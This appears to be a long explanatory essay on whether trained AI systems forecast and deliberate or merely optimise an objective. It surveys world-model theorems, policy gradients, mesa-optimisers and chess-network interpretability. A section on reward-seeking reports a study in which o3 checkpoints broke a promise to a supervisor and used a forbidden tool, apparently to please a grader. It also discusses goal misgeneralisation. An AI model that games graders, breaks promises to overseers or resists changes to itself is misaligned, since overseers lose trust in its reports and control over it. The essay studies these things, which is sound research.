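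Forecasts don't have to be verbal. A rat that presses less for a spoiled food has no words for what it expects. But if a sense of honour counts as forecasting just because it served our ancestors well, the forecasting claim becomes as empty as when bees are said to forecast winters. Yudkowsky also mentioned the Apollo programme, as evidence for thinking in terms of utility, and it is a much better example of forecasting. Nobody had landed on the Moon before, so the engineers couldn't just repeat what had worked on an earlier landing.

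### Reaching an outcome without forecasting it

Ramana Kumar, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes outcome pumps from consequentialists. An *outcome pump* is anything that reliably brings about some outcome from among those an observer thinks could have happened. A *consequentialist* uses its own forecasts to select actions, or did so at some point in its history. A good consequentialist is an outcome pump, but the claim that every outcome pump is a consequentialist is controversial.

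That claim is false as stated. A fire reliably turns a forest into ash from almost any starting point without forecasting anything. Kumar suggested that the claim might hold for outcome pumps that someone could redirect towards other outcomes, which would exclude fire because nobody can redirect it towards building a house.

Yudkowsky answered that people should study powerful outcome pumps first and worry later about how they function, just as physicists can understand work before they understand engines. That is sensible advice for judging whether a machine is dangerous, but it doesn't help with the forecasting claim, which is about how the machine functions.

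*Agent structure problem*, a page on the theory of agents, describes the conjecture that if a system behaves like an agent, it probably has the structure of one. It traces the idea in this field to a short 2019 post by the researcher Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant suggested that the structure might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal, but mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the conjecture was both true and useful.

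The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table, which selects actions without forecasting their consequences. Adlam and colleagues pointed out that such a table would need far too many entries for most purposes. But small tables exist, and those for chess endings play perfectly.

Garrabrant replied that filling in the table may have required something with the structure of an agent. Programmers filled in the chess tables by working out where every move leads, so the forecasting happened years before the game. Garrabrant therefore allowed that the structure could be in the system itself, in its history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention.

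This version of the conjecture is more plausible, but it tells us less about the chooser. A digger wasp that always responds to the same stimulus in the same way would satisfy it if evolution counts as the agent in the wasp's history. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* reports a related view about AI risk. On this view, the problem lies in how hard it is to find a powerful plan, though people look for it in the AI that makes the decisions. If so, something probably has to forecast consequences before a complicated new plan can succeed, but the forecaster could be someone other than the chooser. For example, a courier can follow a planner's instructions without knowing the reasons for them.

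### Minds that training has shaped

In a 2026 debate, some writers on AI suggested that training might shape how a system thinks without making it search for whatever would maximise a result. Suppose two AI systems are assigned to write the same software. One searches for the actions most likely to get it written, and finds that taking over more computers would help. The other has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It might understand the argument for taking over computers and still not act on it, like a person who finds an argument logical but isn't moved by it.

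The behavior of human experts gives this idea some support. Experienced people often see the right move at once, while novices try to decide everything by working out the consequences. But people usually combine the two ways of thinking. A programmer with excellent habits still predicts what a line of code will do, and Klein's fire commanders imagined carrying out the response that had occurred to them.

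Critics replied that people should look at fiercely competitive settings, where working out consequences helps most. They argued that even if someone builds a capable AI that doesn't think this way, someone else could build a stronger one that does. This may correctly predict which systems would win a competition. But the critics thereby concede that a capable system could do without a general search for the best result, so their reply doesn't support a claim about every capable chooser.

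### A proof about flexible choosers

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against internal models in a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without representation*. He proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that turns whenever it senses a wall can cross a room without a map, because it can sense the walls directly. Brooks thought that loops of sensing and acting like this one could produce all intelligent behaviour.

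*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that a powerful chooser must forecast consequences. It proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, because someone could work out the model from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action has a fixed probability of leading to each next state, and these probabilities make up the world model. In the formulas below, P is one of these probabilities, such as the chance that crossing the bridge leads to a jam.

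A goal can consist of several sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. The number of sub-goals is the *goal depth*, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, by completing a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth is then the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative.

The *failure rate*, δ, measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If no agent could succeed more than 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54%. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside, and doesn't require its preferences to obey the axioms of decision theory.

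### Finding the model with either-or goals

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues. Suppose a researcher wants to find out how likely a courier's policy takes a jam on the bridge to be. The researcher gives the courier this goal: either turn left out of the depot and then meet at most r jams in 10 crossings, or turn right and then meet more than r. The courier's first turn shows which alternative it is pursuing. If the true chance of a jam is 20%, the two alternatives have these chances of success:

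| r | At most r jams | More than r jams | Best first turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.7% | 89.3% | Right |
| 1 | 37.6% | 62.4% | Right |
| 2 | 67.8% | 32.2% | Left |
| 3 | 87.9% | 12.1% | Left |

A perfect courier switches from right to left when r reaches 2. This happens only if the chance of a jam is between about 16% and 26%, so the researcher learns this range without seeing a crossing. With 100 crossings, the perfect courier would switch at 20, and the researcher could narrow the range to between 19.6% and 20.6%. More crossings mean more sub-goals, which is why the model becomes more accurate as goal depth increases.

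An imperfect courier makes the switching point less informative. If δ is 0.5, the courier may turn left when r is 1, because a 37.6% chance of success is more than half of 62.4%. The researcher therefore has to allow for the courier switching one step early.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here are some values when P is 0.5:

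| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

At a depth of 3, the bound is too loose to be useful, because an estimate within 0.5 of the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1. At a depth of 101, the estimate must be within about 0.07. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an equally accurate model if it maintains that rate up to a depth of 1,001.

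The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.01, n is 101 and δ is 0, the error can be as large as 0.014, which is more than the probability itself. The agent's policy might then imply that the event never happens.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. But the recovered models were fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

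This result is stronger than some earlier ones. A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby is supposed to show that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" there is just the policy, which could assign the same action to every state. Savage's theorem lets us attribute beliefs to a chooser, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real world. The new theorem recovers probabilities that are approximately true.

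### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals all concern the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect without its policy revealing any of these probabilities. If a courier's only goal is to be across the river within 15 minutes, it needs to know that the bridge is more likely to work than the tunnel, but not how likely. If the tunnel always took 18 minutes, the courier would choose the bridge whether the chance of a jam there was 5% or 50%. The theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's robots, as long as their goals are simple and immediate.

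*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that always tossed a coin between two alternatives like the courier's would do at least half as well as the best agent, but an observer could learn nothing from its choices.

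Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. The researcher can ask the courier to choose between meeting a jam on the next crossing and having several clear crossings in a row. If the chance of a jam is 20%, the chance of seven clear crossings in a row is 21% and the chance of eight is 17%. A perfect courier therefore prefers seven clear crossings to the jam, but prefers the jam to eight clear crossings. From these two choices, the researcher can infer that the chance of a jam is between about 18.8% and 20.3%.

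The most surprising extension covers agents that can't fully see what state they are in, and it holds even in a world where every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that, for the goals in the proof, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random. The agent has to know which alternative is more likely, but it doesn't have to find its way around, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has.

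This makes the extension weaker evidence about intelligent behaviour. Cifuentes notes that the extension might fail if agents also had to reach their goals quickly, since wandering at random would no longer be best. It can also fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes. In a world where everything looks the same, every policy would produce the same observations, so the agent would need no model.

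Real agents are also much better at some things than others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit as goals become deeper. This could happen because small losses multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each step does only 37% as well over 100 steps, and less than 1% as well over 500.

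Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one action and result at a time. An agent shopping online may depend on a single step, such as logging in, and can succeed even if it is completely wrong about pages it never needs. For an action that passes their test, the error bound is much tighter, at about 0.005 instead of 0.07 when P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0. However, the tester has to know the true probability beforehand, so the test can only check an agent's knowledge and can't be used to discover how the world works.

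The theorem assumes competence across many goals, but Lu and colleagues show that this competence is usually uneven. A capable chooser may therefore model accurately what its goals depend on, and model everything else poorly or not at all.

### Containing a model and consulting it

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. The claim that a powerful chooser must forecast consequences requires both.

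Suppose a table lists the courier's correct first turn for every goal with 100 crossings, with "right" beside every r from 0 to 19 and "left" beside every r from 20 upwards. A researcher can work out from the table that the chance of a jam is about 20%, though that figure appears nowhere in it. The courier can follow the table without forecasting a jam, by finding the row for today's goal and turning as instructed.

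A trained network could work in a similar way, with a compact policy instead of a table. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes several uses of a learned world model. A system can run the model when it chooses, to compare possible actions. It can also use the model during training to generate simulated experience, which improves a policy that later acts directly. A system trained this way forecasts during training rather than when it chooses, much as programmers worked out the chess endings beforehand.

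*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the world model from the planner, which uses the model's predictions to pick actions. Engineers can attach different planners to the same world model or use it without one, as in a program that only generates realistic video.

A chooser with access to a world model may not use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave AI agents the option of simulating an action before committing to it. In the paper's example, an agent trapped in a room can break down a reinforced door or crawl through a narrow vent, and can't undo its choice. It can't tell by looking which will work, so it should simulate both. The agents in the study generally failed to take advantage of simulation.

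The theorem therefore rules out one extreme version of Brooks's view, that a chooser could be good at many distant goals without information about how its world works. But the proof doesn't rule out a chooser that responds directly to each situation and goal, using a policy that already contains this information, compressed from experience.

The theorem is about new goals in a world that stays the same, so a change in the world could again help reveal how a chooser works. If the chance of a jam on the bridge rises from 20% to 30%, a courier that forecasts has to change one number, while ten entries in the printed table become wrong. A researcher could tell the courier about the new traffic and then test it on those ten goals before it crosses the bridge again. The courier would probably be consulting something like a model if all ten answers changed at once, and more likely to be using something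 like a table if they changed one by one as it gained experience.

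## Do learned systems optimise an objective instead of deliberating?

A learned system goes through two stages. During training, a procedure adjusts the system's parameters to raise or lower a mathematical objective. During use, the system takes in a situation and produces an action. When critics say that machines only optimise an objective, they have in mind roughly a courier that follows something like a table, without working out where each route leads. Optimising an objective clearly describes only the training stage. Deliberation means comparing options at the moment of choice, so whether a system deliberates depends on what happens during use.

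*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what someone has optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

### Where the objective goes after training

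The trained courier's network can't measure its objective, average travel time, when it picks a route, because nobody knows how long a trip will take until it is over. A network that classifies photographs usually can't measure its training objective in use either, because that objective compares each answer with a label supplied by a person, and the label is missing.

Hubinger and colleagues write that after training, a system's output "no longer depends on the base objective", their name for the training objective. Engineers could delete the code that measured travel times, and the network would keep choosing the same routes. But the objective still explains why the network has these parameters, much as the designer's search explains the shape of the cap.

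Some systems keep learning while in use, as people and rats do, so the reward from one trip can change which route the system takes on the next. But each reward arrives after the choice that led to it, so the system has to make that choice using what it learned earlier.

### One step of training

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust a policy directly, making actions more likely if they earned reward. Suppose a courier's policy consists of two numbers, a preference for the bridge and a preference for the tunnel. The chance of taking the bridge is

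exp(bridge preference) / (exp(bridge preference) + exp(tunnel preference))

Both preferences start at 0, so the chance is 0.50. The courier takes the bridge, arrives on time and gets a reward of 1. A simple policy-gradient rule then makes two changes:

- The preference for the route taken rises by step size × reward × (1 − that route's probability).
- The preference for the other route falls by step size × reward × (the other route's probability).

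With a step size of 0.5, the preference for the bridge rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the preference for the tunnel falls by the same amount. The preferences are now +0.25 and −0.25, so the chance of taking the bridge is about 0.62. A second rewarded trip over the bridge would raise that chance to about 0.71.

The courier uses the reward only to update the two preferences. Choosing the next route requires only those preferences and a random number. The preferences are not estimates of reward, because adding 1,000 to both would leave the probability of choosing each route unchanged, and the tunnel's preference fell to −0.25 although the courier had never tried it.

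A single step can move the policy the wrong way. Suppose the bridge earns the reward on 80% of trips and the tunnel on 50%. If the courier's first trip had been a successful one through the tunnel, training would have made the tunnel more likely. But the courier is equally likely to take either route first, so the average change in the preference for the bridge is (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25) − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25) = +0.0375. Over many trips, these small average gains raise the expected reward. Training optimises the policy in this sense, though the courier never calculates an expected reward when choosing a route.

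### Three ways to build a chooser

Engineers can also build systems that do more at the moment of choice.

| Design | What it computes when choosing | Does it deliberate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct policy | A probability for each action, or simply an action | No, unless the network compares options internally |
| Action scoring | An estimate of the total reward that will follow each action | Only in a weak sense |
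| Tree search | What could follow each action, often many steps ahead, and how good the resulting situations look | Yes |

Action scoring is the borderline case. The system compares its options, and a higher score counts in favour of an option. But a system that only looks up learned scores is model-free, like the courier with a running estimate, so it does not satisfy the forecasting claim.

The type of output a network produces doesn't always show how it chooses. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a network that outputs a score for each action but calculates the scores by searching through a model of what would follow. A direct policy might also compare options inside its network.

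AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, combines a direct policy with tree search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it plays chess. The program's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then follows many lines of play from the current position, although it could simply play the most probable move. Its search favours moves that the network considers probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it hasn't tried often. The program chooses a move according to how often the search took each one.

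For example, suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 70% and a pawn move 30%, but the search finds that the opponent can trap the knight. The positions it reaches after the knight move have an average estimate of −0.2, and those after the pawn move average +0.3. The search therefore tries the pawn move more often, perhaps in 80 of 100 lines of play, and the program would probably play it.

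Training then adjusts the network to agree with the search and to predict the result of the game. Apart from a term that discourages large parameters, it lowers this quantity:

(z − v)² − (sum over moves of s × ln p)

Here z is the final result, v is the network's estimate, s is the share of the search that a move received, and p is the network's probability for that move. If the network estimated 0.2 and the program won, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is 1.03 with the network's original probabilities, and would fall to 0.50 if the network gave the moves probabilities of 20% and 80%. When a similar position next arises, the network should favour the pawn move before any search begins.

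When AlphaZero chooses a move, it deliberates by estimating how good the positions after each possible move are. It can't compute its training objective at that point, because the objective depends on the game's result, z, which is unknown until the game ends.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. With a minute per move, AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues suggest that its selective search is arguably more "human-like". The search is closer to human play than Stockfish's, but AlphaZero still examined about 4.8 million positions a minute, so this gives little support to the claim that it and humans choose by the same process.

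### Are policy gradients free of value?

In the debate about whether brains compare options on a common scale, Hayden and Niv argue that an animal could learn by policy-gradient methods without storing a value for any action. In their example, four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner may settle on the third action and end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The fourth action is as good as the third but has the same weight as the worst action.

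If the third action became unavailable, a chooser that had stored the values 1, 2, 3 and 3 would switch to the fourth, while one with only the weights would have no basis for choosing among the remaining three.

Hayden and Niv cite some evidence that people learn this way. Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw had participants choose between two options and then showed them the outcomes of both. The participants' choices and brain activity suggested that they updated the two options in opposite directions, much as the courier's rule lowered the preference for the tunnel after a good result from the bridge. If participants had been tracking each option's value separately, a good result for one should not have lowered the value of the other.

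The first of Sripada's two replies is that a fully learned policy does convey information about value, because it indicates which behaviour would bring the most value. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best policy is to play each move a third of the time. But this information is about the policy as a whole. If the opponent also plays each move a third of the time, all three moves have the same expected value, so their values alone don't explain why a player should mix them.

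Sripada's other reply is more convincing. During learning, reward works as a common scale. It can combine food and safety in a single number, and it determines how far and in which direction each preference moves. In the courier's first step, a reward of 2 would have moved the preferences twice as far.

The two sides mostly describe different stages. Sripada's account fits learning, and Hayden and Niv's fits the choice a direct policy makes afterwards. Sripada accepts that such a policy can choose without comparing values, and adds that this makes it fast and so useful for controlling routine movements. An engineer could therefore train a delivery robot on a reward that combines speed, safety and fuel, and end up with a network that never weighs them against each other when it operates.

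### Does reward become the goal?

A system that doesn't compute its training objective might still have learned to pursue it. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that systems trained by policy-gradient methods would generally not learn to pursue reward as their main goal. Turner counted reward as a system's main goal if the system would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

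Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The network's computations at that moment mostly concern rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns what the button does. According to Turner, it would have no particular reason to press the button itself, because its training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press it, because the reward could train it to press the button instead of clearing rubbish.

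One objection is that training selects whatever earns the most reward. Turner replied that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as putting rubbish in bins. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people use birth control. Turner accepted that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that a system explicitly searching for reward could be different.

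Large language models weakened one part of this argument. Turner had assumed that a system at the start of training would know nothing about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models have already been trained on text about reward and AI training before anyone rewards them. Turner later acknowledged this and considered reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that pursued the reward signal above all else.

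Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then measured

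grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader is said to reward it − rate when the grader is said to reward its opposite

In each case, the other authority wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. Comparing two copies helps to rule out other explanations. A single copy that had learned only that graders like a certain coding style might have adopted the style because it generalised that preference to users, or simply because the documents mentioned the style so often.

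In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap is more informative than either rate alone because the documents also seem to have drawn attention to honesty in general. Both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than before.

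*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes an even simpler case. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

That answer fits Turner's test unusually well, since the model failed the task in order to satisfy a grader. But the researchers selected this example, and one answer doesn't show a reliable preference. Their measurements also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to achieve something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. So the study is good evidence against the idea that trained models ignore reward when they choose, but it doesn't settle whether reward is their main goal.

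The study also shows that the grader can affect a choice without scoring it. Højmark and colleagues changed what the models did just by changing what the models believed about the grader. If a model seeks reward when deployed, it does so because of something it has learned about reward. And if it compares what the grader would approve of with what the user asked for, it is deliberating in the ordinary sense.

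### Can training produce a system that searches?

Hubinger and colleagues asked whether training could produce a system that does its own optimising, which they called a *mesa-optimizer*. Such a system searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. This objective may differ from the one used in training.

Suppose training rewards a system for reaching doors in mazes, and every door happens to be red. The system might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would earn full reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red boxes, a system that had learned to look for red things would search skilfully for the boxes instead of the doors.

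Training might favour a searcher because search is a general method. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, in which training has a fixed amount of optimisation, P, to spend. The system will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can tune a separate response for each situation, or it can build a search process that provides x units of optimisation in every situation and costs f(x) to build. Each situation then gets

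(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, let P be 1,000 and suppose building each unit of search uses 50 of it. With 10 situations, using all of P for tuning provides 1,000/10 = 100 units for each situation, while using all of it for search provides 1,000/50 = 20. With 100 situations, tuning provides 10 units for each, but search still provides 20. In this example, search is better whenever there are more than 50 situations.

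Search can also be more compact than a list of stored answers. For example, a program that adds up travel times takes less storage than a list that gives a route for every combination of road conditions. A training process that favours simple systems might therefore find a general method for solving mazes, even if it used only one long maze.

There are also reasons to expect that training won't produce systems that search. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a system can do so without searching. Searching takes time, and a training process that penalises slow answers will favour ready-made responses. Most training also improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search process may not improve its performance.

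In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected inner search mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then, and thought it would be hard to detect. AlphaZero did not settle whether learned systems develop such search themselves, because programmers had written its search procedure.

Later experiments confirmed part of the argument, that a system can learn something other than its training objective. Bengio and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a system behaves as intended in training but has learned a different goal. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. However, running to the right doesn't require any search.

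Models that write out their reasoning before they answer provide evidence that looks more like search. The late versions of o3 often explicitly considered what a grader would reward before acting. Hubinger and colleagues had expected search to be easier to learn for models that can save and recall intermediate results, which written reasoning lets them do. But Højmark and colleagues warn that written reasoning often doesn't closely match what a model then does. Training can evidently produce systems that write down comparisons of their options, but researchers need other tests to tell whether those comparisons determine the choice.

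### Testing the words "instead of"

A learned system can both optimise an objective and deliberate. AlphaZero was trained to win, and it also searches through possible lines of play before it moves. Its engineers could switch off the search and have the program play the network's most probable move. The training and parameters would be the same, but the program would no longer examine any lines of play before moving, so training alone doesn't determine whether it deliberates.

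Deliberation does not require training either. The expected-time calculator compared the bridge and the tunnel using a formula that someone had written down. The courier's instruction card involved neither training nor deliberation.

"Optimises" can also be misleading about a simple direct policy. After training, it may only turn inputs into an action when it chooses. The critics are right that such a system doesn't deliberate, but it isn't optimising anything at that moment either.

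Optimisation also shaped human deliberation, so a history of optimisation doesn't rule out deliberation. Natural selection shaped the brain, and people learn from experience which ways of thinking work well. Hubinger and colleagues contrast people with plants, which mostly carry out responses that evolution has already selected. People also search for good actions themselves, so they can do completely new things, such as building computers.

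Hubinger and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the comparison with evolution. Evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly, and they think this favours compact, general methods such as search. Training usually adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so it lacks that pressure. The human case shows that optimisation can produce a chooser that deliberates, but it is weak evidence about how often training will.

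## What happens inside a trained network when it chooses?

Training can produce networks that deliberate and networks that don't, so researchers have to examine each network to find out how it chooses. This is easier than examining a brain, because they can record every number a network computes, change any of them, and run the same choice again.

These numbers are the network's *activations*. Its parameters stay fixed after training, but its activations depend on the situation it is responding to. The network computes them in layers. Each layer works on the results of the one before, and the last layer produces the choice. If a network forecasts, the forecast should appear somewhere in its activations, and changing that forecast should change the choice.

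### Strong chess without a search program

Strong chess programs have usually relied on search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play without it. They took positions from 10 million online games, used the conventional program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained networks to predict these estimates. During a game, the network scores every legal move and a simple rule picks the move with the highest score.

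The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because almost every new game reaches many positions that are not in the training data.

Stockfish had searched ahead to produce the estimates, so some of the forecasting happened before the game, as with the tables of chess endings. The network's strength doesn't show whether, during the game, it recognised promising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or worked out future moves within its own layers.

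### Looking for a future move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of future moves inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. The researchers removed the search and studied the network alone, which produces a probability for each move in a single pass through 15 layers.

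The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. The network has a separate set of activations for each square, so if it looks ahead to the rook move, the activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

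*Activation patching* tests this by copying activations from one run of a network into another. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly changed the network's preferred move. They ran the network on both boards, then reran it on the original board with the activations for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered board. If the correct move's probability fell sharply, the original activations carried information that the network needed.

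Patching the third move's square in layer 10 reduced the *log odds* of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so this reduction would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The first move's square and the square that differed between the boards also mattered, as expected. Patching the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%.

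*Ablation* means switching off part of a network, often by setting some of its numbers to zero. Leela's network contains attention heads, which move information between squares. One head often moved information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

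Other heads correspond to how pieces move. A "rook head", for example, links squares that a rook can travel between. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would be there. This had an equally large effect in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network apparently computes what the rook would attack from h4 while the rook is still on another square.

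The third method is *probing*, which means training a small model to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. The researchers' probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the original probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the network forecasts moves and uses the forecasts to choose. But Jenner and colleagues filtered a set of 900,000 puzzles to find ones that were hard to solve by simple rules, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also studied only the best line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares different lines.

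### Comparing two lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and the network gave each a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. Its choice therefore depended partly on what would happen later in each line. This fits the definition of deliberation, although nobody had programmed the network to compare lines.

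Cruz also found that the fifth move affected the choice in most types of longer puzzle. Probes could recover a little information about the seventh move, the player's own fourth. The head that carried information back from the third move's square did the same for the later moves, and it responded to similar patterns of squares wherever they occurred in the line. This suggests that the network uses a general method rather than a separate rule for each distance.

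Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and suggested testing networks on chess with slightly different rules. The distinction may not matter much for the forecasting claim. If the network represents where a line of play leads, even through pattern matching, and this changes its choice, it is using a forecast. The distinction matters more for predicting how well the network would cope with unfamiliar positions.

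### Puzzles that the network solves and then forgets

A network can also work out the right move and then play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network with the *logit lens*. This method feeds an earlier layer's activations straight into the network's output stage, skipping the layers in between, to show which move the network would have chosen at that point.

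They found 8,648 puzzles that the network solved in an earlier layer but got wrong in its final output. They chose these puzzles by nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, which gave 23,601 solved puzzles, so the failures were not rare. They also checked that the network could find the rest of the winning line after the correct first move.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that look-ahead was still working, which suggests that the earlier layers had not simply found the correct move by luck. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the single connection from the third move's square to the first move's square reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

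The network also estimates each player's chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so a program that compared the two estimates before moving would have preferred the correct move. The network alone doesn't make this comparison, because it chooses in one pass and getting the estimates requires running it again on each new position.

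In 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, the player had to sacrifice material, and 76.9% of the correct moves gave check. The network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers had learned a general preference for safe play, which makes sense in ordinary games but fails when a sacrifice wins.

They tested this by *steering*, or pushing a network's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. They found a direction that strengthened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same steering on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions had much less effect, so the preference for safety was probably a main cause of the failures.

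The last layers still help the network far more than they hurt it. In a tournament among versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, and the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1670.

The training objective doesn't explain the failures either. Training teaches the network to match the results of a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the objective would have favoured that move if these positions had come up in training. The network seems to have learned a preference that helped it meet the objective in its training games, and to have applied that preference to positions where it didn't help.

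### Having a forecast and acting on it

In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's network is much like a courier who works out that the bridge will be jammed today but takes it anyway, because it is usually faster. The courier's forecast is accurate and may even have made the tunnel a little more tempting, but the courier still chose out of habit. In the puzzle where cutting one connection lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, look-ahead had evidently made that move more likely, but not likely enough for the network to choose it.

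A probe shows only that the activations contain a forecast. Patching and ablation show whether the forecast affects the choice, but even a forecast with a large effect may not decide it. To find out what decided the choice, Sandmann and colleagues had to look for a competing influence and weaken it.

The forecasting claim is therefore partly true of this network. It uses forecasts, which seem to matter a lot in hard puzzles, but its general preferences can outweigh them. It still plays very well, so a capable chooser does not always have to follow its forecasts.

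### A network that builds a route

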